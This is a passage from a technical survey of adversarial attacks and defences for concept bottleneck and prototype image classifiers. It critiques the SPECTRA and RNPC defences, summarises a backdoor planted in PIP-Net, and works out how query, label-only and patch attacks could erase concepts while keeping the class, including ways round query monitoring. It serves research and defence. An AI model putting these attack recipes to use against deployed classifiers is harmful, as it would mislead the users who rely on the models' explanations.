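| Weight of the added loss | Class accuracy | Reported smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
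| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49 million |

According to the abstract, SPECTRA raises the smallest change from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2%, but no row of the table shows both. The model with a norm of 4,249.58 lost 10.6 points of accuracy, and the one that lost about two points has a norm of 14.3. The best accuracy, 77.3%, came from a very small weight, and the recommended setting of 0.083 gives accuracy seven points lower.

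The large norms also cannot be changes to concept scores. The largest possible change moves all 312 scores from one end of their range to the other and has length √312, or 17.7. If changing the prediction for a correctly classified photograph took a longer change than that, the class head would predict the same species for every photograph. With 15 species, the accuracy would then be about 7%, not 61.6%.

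Even 14.3 can't be typical, because the class has to change somewhere on the straight line between the scores of two correctly classified birds of different species. Their distances to the nearest boundary add up to no more than the length of that line, which is at most 17.7, so they can't both exceed 8.9. The table calls the norm "relative", but the paper doesn't explain what it is relative to.

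The added loss can also reward a useless class head. Suppose training changes the toy classifier's sum to

0.002c1 + 0.001c2 − 0.001c3 + 0.9

The smallest change for the example hawk is now about 368, which makes the added loss much lower. But the sum is positive for any possible scores, so the classifier labels every bird a hawk. The ordinary class loss penalizes this, but the added loss can outweigh it because it can fall without limit.

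SPECTRA computes δ from the true concept labels and the class head's weights. The concept predictor doesn't appear in the added loss, so that loss doesn't train it to resist pixel changes. An attacker could still erase "striped wing", and if the class head has become less sensitive to concepts, it may even be easier to do so without changing the class.

### From concept scores to pixels

Sridhar argues that a larger distance in concept space also protects against pixel attacks. Sridhar assumes that the concept predictor is Lipschitz continuous, meaning the concept scores change by at most L times the length of the pixel change. A concept change of length ‖δ‖ then requires a pixel change of length at least ‖δ‖/L. This is correct, but L can be very large for a deep network, which makes the guaranteed minimum tiny.

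Theorem 1 of the paper goes further. It says that a longer concept change always takes a longer pixel change, and that the difference between the two pixel changes is at least 1/L times the difference between the concept changes. This does not follow from Lipschitz continuity, and a predictor with two pixels and two concepts disproves it:

c1 = p

c2 = 0.1q

Here L is 1, and the predictor is locally invertible, as the theorem also requires. Raising c2 by 0.1 requires a change of 1 in pixel q, while raising c1 by 0.2 requires a change of 0.2 in pixel p. The second concept change is twice as large as the first but needs a pixel change only a fifth as large.

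The mistake is to subtract one minimum from another. Lipschitz continuity sets a minimum length for each pixel change, but the minimums don't show how the actual lengths compare. A defence that moves the class boundary further away in concept space may therefore leave a pixel attack just as easy, and only tests on pixels can show whether it helps. The paper shows two altered albatross photographs for which the undefended model's output changed and SPECTRA's did not, but it gives no success rates for pixel attacks.

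### Allowing for wrong attributes

Another approach accepts that an attacker will change some attributes and tries to get the class right anyway. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, start from a model with two parts. A neural network gives probabilities for attributes such as colour and shape. A probabilistic circuit, a model of which attributes and classes occur together, then gives the probability of each class for every combination of attributes. The model combines them as

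P(class | image) = sum over all combinations a of P(a | image) × P(class | a)

An attack that changes a sign's predicted color from red to blue shifts probability to combinations of concepts that may never occur in the training data, and the circuit's outputs for those combinations can be poor.

The robust version, RNPC, groups the combinations by class. It first finds the smallest number of attributes, D, in which common combinations from two different classes differ. It then assigns to each class its own combinations and any rare ones within

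r = (D − 1) / 2, rounded down

attributes of them. The weight of a class is the total probability of its group. Error-correcting codes work in the same way, by replacing a damaged message with the nearest valid one.

Suppose there are two signs, (red, circle, slash) and (blue, square, arrow), and each attribute has only these two values. The signs differ in three attributes, so r is 1. For an image of the first sign, the network gives each correct attribute a probability of 90%, but an attack then raises the probability of blue to 90%. The exact combination (red, circle, slash) now has a probability of only 8.1%, but the group of combinations that differ from it in at most one attribute has 82.8%, so RNPC still picks the right sign.

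Chen and Zhao prove that the class probabilities of RNPC change by at most the largest relative change in any group's probability. If the attack only moves probability within groups, the bound is zero and the prediction stays the same. Otherwise, the bound can be too loose to help. In the example, the probability of the second sign's group rises from 2.8% to 17.2%, a relative change of more than 5, so the bound is above 5 even though the change it limits can never exceed 1.

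A second theorem compares RNPC with the original model. It assumes that the attribute network is randomised and satisfies differential privacy, which here means that no allowed pixel change can alter the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε. With K attributes, the limit on the change is then

RNPC: e^(Kε) − 1

original model: (number of combinations / 2) × (e^(Kε) − 1)

This compares upper limits, so it does not prove that RNPC is more robust on every image. The comparison also needs a very stable attribute network, because the RNPC limit is below 1 only if Kε is below 0.69. Chen and Zhao describe the networks in their tests as ordinary two-layer perceptrons and do not mention such randomisation.

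RNPC performed well in tests where the classes were far enough apart. In one dataset, each image shows five handwritten digits side by side, with the digits as attributes and their sum as the class. Chen and Zhao allowed only combinations that differ in all five digits between classes, so r is 2. They used PGD to change one digit's prediction at a time. At a budget of 0.11 per pixel value, the original model's class accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. With two digits under attack, RNPC still led the best other model by up to 37 points. The lead tended to shrink when the attack covered more than two digits.

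RNPC did less well on traffic signs. Attacking one attribute also changed others, because the attribute network had learned to associate them. For example, it used diamond shapes as a clue to the colour white. As the attack budget grew, RNPC's lead over a standard CBM gradually disappeared. Adversarial training of the attribute network reduced these side effects and restored the lead.

These attacks target the attributes. An attacker who knew the grouping could target the class instead, changing just enough attributes to move the predicted attributes out of the correct group. Similar classes would make this easy. If any two species in a dataset differ in only one or two concepts, r is 0 for the whole dataset and RNPC tolerates no wrong attributes. Setting r higher than the formula allows doesn't help. When Chen and Zhao set r to 5 on the five-digit images, every combination belonged to every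 class, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without the attack.

RNPC also doesn't correct the attributes it shows the user. In the sign example, it identifies the sign correctly but still reports that it is blue. This works well for a car that only needs the class. But making the class prediction more tolerant of wrong concepts also makes it easier to change the concepts without changing the class.

### A different attack on prototype networks

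Concept bottlenecks have a security advantage over prototype networks, another kind of interpretable model, but it concerns attacks on the model itself. A prototype network stores patches of training pictures and classifies a new picture by how closely its parts match them. It might explain "hawk" by showing a stored image of a hawk's beak. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed that an attacker can make such explanations absurd with little loss of accuracy.

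In one study, researchers replaced the stored bird patches in ProtoViT, a prototype network for CUB, with the best-matching patches from photographs of cars, then trained the network for ten more epochs. Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best of three underlying transformers, and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. In one example, the network classified a bird as a least auklet mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight.

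A second attack planted a backdoor in PIP-Net, a prototype network for medical images. The network was trained to give the opposite diagnosis whenever a small trigger appeared in a corner of the picture, while keeping the explanation close to the original. On skin lesions, the best version of the attack changed the diagnosis for 91.0% of pictures with the trigger. Accuracy on pictures without the trigger fell by only 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

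Baniecki and Biecek argue that attackers cannot manipulate concept bottleneck models (CBMs) by swapping stored patches, because CBMs learn each concept from labels and store no patches. They also expect backdoors to be easier to notice in CBMs, since a user can compare a named concept with the picture. Both arguments are plausible, but they are based on the design of CBMs rather than on an attack against one. PIP-Net also has no stored patches to replace, so the first advantage isn't unique to CBMs.

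Both attacks require access to the model or its training. An attacker who changes only the input image has to exploit weaknesses the model already has. Concept labels don't remove those weaknesses, as the concept erasure attacks on CBMs show. Even the trigger in the corner differs from an adversarial patch, because it works only on a network the attacker has trained to respond to it.

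## What a query attack on concept predictions would need

A literature search found no published attack that changes the concept predictions of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) through queries alone. One may exist under another name, but in 2026 Sridhar still listed black-box attacks as future work. Other attacks on CBMs need more access. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker poisons the training data so that a certain pattern of concepts triggers a chosen class. This backdoor worked in 53.29% of cases when the attacker had to trigger it through the image, but an attacker can't plant it through queries.

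Researchers have run query attacks on two kinds of classifier related to CBMs: those that return an explanation map and those that give an image several labels. The number of queries needed to attack a CBM has to be inferred from those experiments and from calculation.

### Query attacks on explanation maps

An explanation map shows how strongly each pixel influenced the predicted class. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, changed the map and kept the class, much as a concept attack would change the concepts and keep the class. Their attack, AttaXAI, needs a service that returns the class scores and the map with every reply. It takes a target map from a second picture and uses natural evolution strategies (NES) to minimise

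α × (distance from the target map) + β × (change in the class scores)

They tested five kinds of map on two ImageNet networks and two CIFAR-100 networks, with 100 random pairs of pictures per setting and 50,000 queries per pair. The predicted class never changed. In many runs, the map stopped getting closer to its target after about 25,000 queries.

Tamam and colleagues set no threshold for success, so it is harder to say how often their attack succeeded. They also found that a smaller distance doesn't always make the new map more convincing. An attack on a yes/no concept is easier to judge because it succeeds when the concept's score crosses 0.5.

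The attack has no fixed perturbation budget either. For VGG16 on ImageNet, going from 10,000 to 50,000 queries cut the average map error by about a third but more than tripled the average squared change to the picture, from 0.010 to 0.033. At 0.033, the typical change per pixel value is 0.18. That would be easy to see if pixel values range from 0 to 1, but would be about 10 of 255 brightness levels if they are rescaled as inputs to ImageNet networks usually are.

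Attacking a concept prediction could be easier than attacking an explanation map, because the attacker may want to change only one concept, while a map for a 224 × 224 picture has about 50,000 values. It could also be harder if the attacker wants to keep the class the same. The map is calculated after the class and doesn't affect it, but the class in a strict CBM depends on the concepts, so changing one may change the class too.

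Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) did the reverse in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, changing the class while keeping the map similar. They first ran a white-box attack on a substitute network and its map. A genetic algorithm then combined and mutated the resulting pictures, using the target's outputs to choose between them. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, the attack fooled DenseNet-169 99% of the time with an average of 210 queries, and ResNet-50 every time with an average of 189.

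These counts are low partly because the search starts from pictures that already fool a similar substitute network. The attacker also cannot see the target's maps, so they can use queries only to check whether the class has changed. They have to rely on the similarity of the map carrying over from the substitute.

### Query attacks on classifiers with several labels

A multi-label classifier predicts separately whether each label applies, so it might detect a person, a bicycle and a road in the same picture. A concept predictor with yes/no concepts does the same for concepts. Attacks on multi-label classifiers are therefore the closest evidence on how well queries can change concept predictions, although these classifiers have no class head that depends on the labels.

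In *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks from multi-class to multi-label models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adapted three score-based and five label-only attacks to multi-label models. When the goal was to hide every label, most of the attacks succeeded on more than 60% of pictures against the model ML-GCN and more than 30% against ML-LIW. Results also varied with the goal, which the researchers attribute to correlations between labels.

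Hiding a single label is closer to concept erasure. Kong, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Multilabel Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Only With Predicted Labels* that an attacker can do this without seeing any scores. They adapted the boundary attack and also built one based on differential evolution, which combines candidate images and keeps the better ones. The second attack needed fewer queries and made smaller changes.

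Making a multi-label classifier predict absent labels is the equivalent of concept introduction. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) tested nine attacks on two models and four datasets and found that showing more labels is harder. Some attacks still made every label in a dataset appear with a high success rate. A CBM might resist such attacks better, because a bird image predicted to have all 112 concepts would probably no longer get its original class.

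### Keeping the class while a concept changes

To erase concept j without changing the class, an attacker who sees the scores can combine both goals into one number to minimise within the perturbation budget:

cⱼ + μ × max(0, κ − m)

Here cⱼ is the concept's score, m is the original class's lead over the runner-up, κ is a small safety margin and μ is a large weight. The second term is zero as long as m exceeds κ, so it affects the search only when the lead gets small. In the white-box attacks of Sinha and colleagues, the class term is always active. A random search can skip the combined objective and accept only changes that lower cⱼ without changing the class.

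Correlated concepts make this harder. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, studied the problem in white-box attacks on multi-label classifiers. In one example, an attack on "bicycle" also changed "person" at larger perturbation budgets. Adding a term to hold the other labels fixed often made things worse, because its gradient pointed almost opposite to the attack's gradient. They suspect that the classifier has learned misleading correlations between labels.

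Their solution is to remove the part of each step that would affect the other labels. If a is the gradient of the attack and b the gradient of whatever has to stay fixed, the step follows

a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b

which is perpendicular to b. To a first approximation, such a step leaves the other labels' total loss unchanged. An attacker could use the same formula on a CBM with b as the gradient of the class lead.

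The toy classifier shows when the constraint becomes expensive. The hawk's lead is 2c1 + c2 − c3 − 1.5, or 0.9 for the example photograph. Erasing the striped wing takes a drop of 0.3 in c2, and erasing the curved beak takes a drop of 0.4 in c1. Suppose each concept responds equally strongly to pixel changes. Two things can then vary:

- The pixel changes that affect the beak and the wing can be unrelated, or they can overlap so that lowering one score also lowers the other by 80% as much.
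- The lead can be 0.9, or it can be 0.2 if the constant in the formula is −2.2 instead of −1.5.

The table gives the smallest overall pixel change that erases the concept without losing the hawk, as a multiple of the change needed if the class didn't matter:

| Concept to erase | Unrelated, lead 0.9 | Unrelated, lead 0.2 | Overlapping, lead 0.9 | Overlapping, lead 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped wing | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
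| Curved beak | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.11 | 2.21 |

The constraint adds almost nothing when the lead is wide, but when the lead is narrow and the concepts overlap, erasing the beak takes more than twice the change, because the attacker has to find pixels that lower the beak score and support the hawk in some other way. A larger change usually takes more steps and so more queries, and it may exceed the budget. The size of the change and the number of queries needed to attack one concept therefore depend on the photograph and the class head as well as on the concept predictor.

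### Four levels of access

What the service returns determines which search the attacker can use:

| What the attacker gets | How to change a concept | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Every concept score, and the class | Estimate gradients or search at random | Side effects on the class and other concepts |
| The class and a list of the concepts present | Search along the concept's threshold | Needs a suitable starting picture |
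| Class probabilities, with a known linear class head | Calculate the concept scores, then estimate gradients from them | Too few classes, or rounded probabilities |
| The class only | Attack a substitute model and submit the result | No way to confirm success |

**Concept scores.** Each reply contains all K concept scores, so the queries that estimate one gradient for an ordinary class attack now estimate K gradients. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBAK*, reuse replies in this way to put several chosen classes at the top of a classifier's list. For every random change z and every target class c, they calculate

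P_c(x + z) − P_c(x)

and give each target its own weight. Their method also covers multi-label classifiers, although it assumes probabilities that add up to one, which concept scores need not do.

The estimates are as noisy as before, but the attacker knows fairly accurately how the concepts respond to the directions already tried. Suppose one small step changes the three toy scores by (−0.01, −0.04, 0) and another changes them by (0.02, 0.01, −0.01). The first lowers the hawk's lead by 0.06 and the second raises it by 0.06. Together, the two steps lower the wing score by 0.03 and leave the lead unchanged.

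Two directions were enough here because only the lead had to stay fixed. Each additional quantity that must stay fixed requires another direction. Erasing one of 112 concepts while holding the other 111 exactly in place would take at least 112 directions, or 224 queries per step with two queries per direction, one on each side. A hundred steps would take 22,400 queries. Most attackers would need far fewer, since a concept score of 0.05 can change a little without anyone reading the concept as present.

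When the classifier is very confident about a concept, the concept's score can change slowly at first. With the usual sigmoid function, the slope of a score c is c(1 − c) times the slope of the raw score, a factor of 0.25 at c = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at c = 0.99. The attacker can recover the raw score by calculating log(c / (1 − c)), unless the service rounds the scores so much that small changes disappear.

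If the service returns only the class and the concepts present, the attacker can adapt a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump. The attack succeeds if the model reports the wing as absent and still predicts "hawk". Another photograph of the same species, on which the model misses the wing, is a better starting picture than random noise, which the model is unlikely to classify as a hawk.

From there, the attack works its way back towards the original photograph. It may end up where both answers are about to change, so that a wrong step either restores the wing or loses the hawk. The share of small random steps that satisfy both conditions there is

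1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

where ρ is the cosine between the direction that erases the concept fastest and the one that increases the class lead fastest. In the toy classifier with unrelated concepts, the share is 18% for the wing and 10% for the beak. When the beak and wing overlap as in the table above, it falls to 6% for the beak. An ordinary attack at a single boundary gets about 50%.

The attacker can reduce this problem by estimating both boundaries from the same replies, since each reply gives separate answers for the wing and the class. But a yes/no answer changes only if the concept is close to its threshold, so one set of queries gives useful gradients for at most a few of the K concepts.

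**Class scores and a known class head.** A service might hide its concept scores but publish the weights of its class head, perhaps to explain how it weighs the concepts. If it also returns class probabilities, an attacker may be able to calculate the concept scores. With a softmax output, the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their raw scores. That difference is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant, so each pair of classes gives one linear equation.

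For the CUB model with 200 species and 112 concepts, this gives 199 equations for 112 unknowns. They determine every concept if the matrix of weight differences has full rank, which means that no combination of concept changes leaves all the equations unaffected. The number of equations alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a version of the toy classifier with four classes gives

2c1 + c2 − c3 = 2.4

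c2 + c3 = 1.0

c1 + c3 = 1.1

The only solution is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the scores of the example hawk. If the third equation were c1 − c3 = 0.7 instead, the first equation would be the second plus twice the third, so it would add no information. The scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 would then fit too.

Sridhar's model has 15 classes and 312 concepts. Its class probabilities give 14 equations, so the concept scores can change in at least 298 independent ways without affecting any class probability. Each score must lie between 0 and 1, which narrows the possibilities but doesn't normally determine the scores.

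Even with 200 classes, the calculation needs precise probabilities. A service that reports four decimal places may show zero for most species, and each zero removes an equation. If the service reports only the top five probabilities, four equations remain. Errors are largest for concepts with little weight in any class, and these are often the concepts an attacker can change most easily without changing the predicted class. The calculation also fails if the model has a path around the bottleneck, as some post-hoc CBMs do, because that path adds an unknown amount to every class score.

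An attacker who sees only the class label can only guess whether an attack has erased a concept. CUB is public, so the attacker could train a similar CBM, run a white-box erasure attack on it and submit the altered photograph, but the answer "hawk" wouldn't show whether the wing concept was gone. More queries can show where the class changes, but that boundary depends on all the concepts together, and the attacker can't separate their effects.

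The success rate of such an attack would depend on how well concept changes transfer between models. Sridhar mentions that 73% of attacks transferred between architectures, but doesn't describe the test. Sridhar's attacks also aim to change the class, so the figure is weak evidence about attacks that have to preserve it.

### Defences that leave the explanation intact

Returning only the class is safest for the operator, but it turns the CBM into an ordinary classifier for the user. A doctor could no longer check whether the model has found a bone spur or correct the model with an intervention.

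Distorting the concept scores causes a similar problem. A service could reverse the scores within each half of the range, as the simple version of Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) does with class margins. It would report 1.5 − c for a concept that is present and 0.5 − c for one that is absent, so every concept would keep its yes/no reading. But a hawk with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 would be reported with scores of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.3, which give a sum of −0.1 instead of 1.1. The service would then label the image a hawk while reporting concept scores that imply it isn't one.

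The distortion would mislead a user who trusts the explanation, and an attacker who knows the class head could detect the distortion. If the service also returned accurate class probabilities, the attacker might recover the true scores from them. The damage would be worse on knee x-rays, because the concepts are numbers without a threshold, so any distortion changes the reported diagnosis.

Returning yes/no concepts is a reasonable compromise. The user can still read the explanation and the attacker has to use a slower search, but the user no longer sees which concepts the model is unsure about. Another option, from *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, 2022), is to calculate graded scores with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off. Lockhart uses it to keep extra information out of the scores, not to stop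 attacks. If each query switches off a new random set of parts, the scores will also be slightly noisy, but an attacker can reduce the noise by averaging repeated queries.

Query monitoring doesn't affect the explanation. Detectors such as Blacklight compare the submitted pictures, so the same check applies whether the attacker targets the class or a concept. A query attack on a concept also produces a long run of similar pictures. Monitoring is therefore the natural first defence for a CBM, although adaptive attacks have beaten Blacklight on ordinary classifiers, and attacks through a substitute model leave it little to detect.

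### An experiment to measure the query cost

The existing results leave a very wide range. Square Attack often needs fewer than a hundred queries to cause any wrong class, while AttaXAI used 50,000 to copy a map. An experiment on CUB could narrow this down:

1. **Train the models.** Use the processed dataset with 200 species and 112 concepts, and a linear class head. Train joint, sequential and Robust Concept Learning models, each with three random seeds.
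2. **Choose the targets.** Pick 500 test photographs that every model classifies correctly. For each photograph, choose one present concept to erase and one absent concept to introduce, and use only concepts that every model predicts correctly. This avoids counting the "erasure" of a concept that the bird never had.
3. **Set the success rule.** The target concept must cross 0.5 and the class must stay the same after the attacker saves the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255. Record how many other concepts also cross their thresholds.
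4. **Run an attack for each level of access.** With concept scores, compare an NES attack with a version of Square Attack that rejects any change of class. With yes/no answers, adapt HopSkipJump. With class probabilities, first calculate the concepts from the published weights. With labels only, transfer pictures from a substitute CBM.
5. **Add comparisons.** A white-box attack with the same budget shows roughly how much is possible. Random noise shows how often concepts change by accident. Repeating the score-based attacks without the class constraint shows how much that constraint costs.

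The score-based attacks could have a limit of 10,000 queries and the label-only attack 50,000. The count should include queries used to find a starting picture, and the results should show the success rate at several query limits, not just an average over successful attacks.

A second test could require the attack to change several concepts at once. It could follow the tests in *JMA* (2024), which presents an attack that can target a whole list of labels. Those tests change a set number of entries in a picture's label list and count a success only if the model returns exactly the new list. Here the new list could differ from the original in one, two, four or eight concepts. JMA's tests use only lists that occur in the training data, but this restriction wouldn't suit processed CUB, where each species has a single list. A different list from the training data would usually belong to another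 species, while the attack has to keep the original species.

With 500 photographs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points for one trained model, which is enough to tell whether query attacks come close to the white-box result. The three seeds would show how much the rate varies between training runs. To test the explanation from the toy classifier, researchers could compare the query counts with the class lead, the concept's weight, and the overlap between the gradients of the concept and the class lead. They can calculate these values because they have the model.

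The experiment would also test the Robust Concept Learning models with gradient-free attacks for the first time. The models would fail if a query attack erased more of their concepts than the white-box attack did. The researchers should then repeat all the query attacks with Blacklight running, using versions that adapt when it rejects their queries.

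## What a patch attack on concept predictions would need

A literature search found no tests of a patch, digital or printed, against the concept predictions of a CBM. Sinha and colleagues' attacks change every pixel slightly, and Mehrotra and colleagues did not test their defence against patches that target the concepts it uses. The evidence on whether such a patch would work therefore comes from related attacks and from tests of which pixels a concept predictor uses.

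Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, come close to the goal, though not with a patch. They attack rules that link concepts to a class, such as "a sign that is not octagonal is not a stop sign". To break this rule, the attacker needs a picture that the network still classifies as a stop sign but no longer recognises as octagonal, which is concept erasure with the class unchanged. The network is an ordinary classifier, and a small linear model attached to one of its hidden layers predicts each concept. If o is the score for "octagonal" and s the score for "stop sign", one simple version of the attack maximises

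(1 − o) × s

For a clean picture with o = 0.9 and s = 0.95, the product s(1 − o) is 0.095. If the attack erases the octagon but keeps the sign, with o = 0.2 and s = 0.9, the product rises to 0.72. If the attack also loses the sign, with s = 0.1, the product is only 0.08. Because the product is high only when the attack meets both goals, it doesn't need the weights α and β that Sinha and colleagues had to choose. But the attack is white-box and can change pixels anywhere in the picture.

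### Patches that also change the explanation

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, made patches that change the class and hide their own influence. They targeted Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heatmap of the regions that raise a class's score. With an ordinary adversarial patch, the heatmap for the wrong class lights up at the patch and gives the attack away. Subramanya and colleagues therefore minimised

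(loss for the chosen class) + λ × (share of the heatmap inside the patch)

The patch was 64 × 64 pixels, or 8.2% of the picture, and sat in a corner away from the main object. A perfectly even heatmap would put 8.2% of its total inside the patch. The table gives the results for randomly chosen target classes on ImageNet:

| Network | Patch | Chosen class predicted | Heatmap inside patch |
|---|---|---|---|
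| VGG19 | ordinary | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| VGG19 | hidden | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | ordinary | 100% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | hidden | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | hidden | 93.6% | 5.3% |

Adding the second goal lowered the attack's success rate by 22 percentage points on VGG19 and by much less on the other two networks. It did not lower the success rate on GAIN, whose developers had trained it to produce better heatmaps. The hidden patch made GAIN predict the chosen class on 94.7% of pictures, with only 3.2% of the heatmap inside the patch.

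Subramanya and colleagues also claim that the patches stay hidden from a different kind of map, made by sliding a small black box over the picture and recording how far the class score falls. This is only partly true. On GAIN, the share of that map inside the patch fell from 80.4% to 31.6%, but that is still almost four times the patch's share of the picture's area.

These digital, white-box results show that one small region can control both the class and the heatmap. They are weaker evidence about concepts, because the attacks targeted the class and Grad-CAM is computed after the class. They also suggest that drawing a heatmap for "curved beak" and looking for a bright sticker may not catch a concept patch, since an attacker could optimise the patch against that check too.

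A patch can also appear as its own concept. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a method that discovers concepts without a fixed list identified banana patches as a distinct concept. A CBM scores only the concepts its developer lists, so unless "sticker" is one of them, a patch can appear in the explanation only by changing the scores of the listed concepts.

Handwriting might work as a patch against post-hoc CBMs that take their concepts from CLIP. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed that CLIP could mistake an apple for an iPod when the apple had a handwritten "iPod" label. A "striped" label might raise a CLIP-based score for stripes in the same way, but this is an inference from CLIP's behaviour as a classifier.

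### Whether a patch can work from elsewhere in the picture

An attacker can't easily put a sticker on a wild hawk but could put one on a bird feeder. That sticker could change the "curved beak" score only if the concept predictor also uses pixels outside the beak.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found signs that a concept score can depend on pixels outside the body part it names. They mapped the pixels that influenced each score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. This happened both with joint training and when the concept predictor learned from concept labels alone. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) gives a similar example for bill length. But this evidence comes from a few example pictures,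 and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that such maps may not suit concept bottlenecks.

Covering parts of the picture is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the body part that a CUB concept describes or the part for an unrelated concept. In a standard CBM, the concept's score changed by an average of 0.113 when the mask covered the relevant part and 0.107 when it covered the other part. For a concept embedding model (CEM), a variant that represents each concept by a vector, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. The model could still predict the tail's colour with the tail covered, presumably from the head and body.

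An optimised change to an image can move a concept's score much further than a mask does, as an experiment with simple drawings shows. Each drawing has several fixed places, each with either a triangle or a square, and the concepts record which shape is where. The shapes are independent, so the model gains nothing by looking at the wrong place. In a seven-layer CBM, masking an unrelated shape moved a concept's score by only 0.052 on average. But when Raman and colleagues used PGD to find the worst change outside the concept's own area, the score moved by 1.000, the largest amount possible. The small changes under masking are therefore weak evidence that an optimised pattern would also have little effect.

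This is the closest measured result to an attack with a patch placed outside the concept's area. The attacker still had far more freedom than a patch would allow, because PGD could change every pixel outside that area by any amount. Newer designs reduced the change in concept predictions to 0.724 for the CEM and 0.635 for a probabilistic CBM, and adversarial training did not bring it below 0.6.

On real birds, the labels also encourage the model to look in the wrong place. Raman and colleagues offer a theorem about this. Suppose the model already knows s other concepts, each of which has a value that occurs with probability at least β and that predicts the target concept with an error of at most α. They conclude that some predictor can then get the target right without looking at it, with an error of at most

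α + (1 − β)ˢ

With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten such clues, the limit is about 8%. But the theorem as stated omits the assumption that the clues are not redundant. If all ten clues are copies of one concept that is present in 30% of pictures, and the target is a coin flip in the other 70%, no predictor that uses only the clues can have an error below 35%. The idea behind the theorem still applies to CUB, which has many clues that are not copies of each other.

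Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the usual majority-vote labels agree with the labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that predicted just what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% on the benchmark, well below the 97% of the original CBMs. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, but much of the gap must come from predicting attributes typical of the species. They also covered the relevant parts of the birds and found that a CEM's scores barely changed.

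### Models that tie concepts to places

One remedy is to limit what each score can depend on. Saralajew and colleagues replaced the usual image network with BagNet, which computes each feature from a small square of 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. This lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores from 72% to 43%. The local scores still didn't always depend on the right part. When the model learned from majority-vote labels, it used the head to predict concepts of the body, wing and tail.

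Suppose a local model scores each concept by its highest value at any position in the picture. A sticker on the feeder couldn't erase "curved beak", because it would leave the value at the beak unchanged and so couldn't lower the maximum. It could still introduce a concept by producing a high enough value at one position.

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) keeps a large vision transformer and adds a summary vector, or token, for each of 12 body parts. The model can use only the wing token to predict a wing concept. To place the tokens correctly, it needs training pictures with marked body parts, and marking about 27 pictures gives roughly three quarters of the improvement from marking all of them. Species accuracy hardly changes.

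Ramachandram calls this grounding a structural guarantee, but it applies to tokens and not to pixels. The wing token is a weighted average over a 32 × 32 grid of picture cells, and a cell's weight is proportional to e raised to the power

match + log g − d² / (2σ²)

"Match" is how well the cell fits the wing token, g is the model's estimate that the cell belongs to the bird, and d is the distance from the usual position of a wing. The width σ starts at 5 cells in training. At that width, a sticker 10 cells away, almost a third of the picture's width, loses 10²/50 = 2 in the exponent. If the model treats the sticker as part of the bird, and the sticker's match is more than 2 higher than that of a cell exactly where the wing should be, the sticker gets more weight than that cell. The transformer has also mixed information between cells before this step, so even a cell on the wing can contain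 information from the sticker. Only an attack on the pixels would show how much protection the design gives.

### Telling deception from occlusion

If a sticker covers a hawk's beak and the model stops predicting "curved beak", the new prediction may be correct. Annotators for the original CUB labels could mark an attribute as not visible, but the majority-vote labels do not allow for this.

A fair test therefore repeats each trial with a plain patch of the same size in the same place. Suppose 500 photographs show a striped wing, and both patches cover part of it:

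| | Plain patch erases the stripes | Plain patch leaves them |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch erases them | 180 | 120 |
| Adversarial patch leaves them | 20 | 180 |

The adversarial patch erased the concept in 300 photographs (60%) and the plain patch in 200 (40%), so the pattern itself accounts for 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The margin would be 6.1 points if the two patches had been tried on different photographs.

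Even the 20 points measure the attacker's control rather than the model's mistakes. When a patch covers most of the wing, "no stripes visible" can be a reasonable answer whatever the patch looks like. A patch that leaves the whole wing in view would give the clearest evidence, because every erased stripe prediction would then be an error. CUB marks the positions of 15 body parts, so such placements can be chosen automatically.

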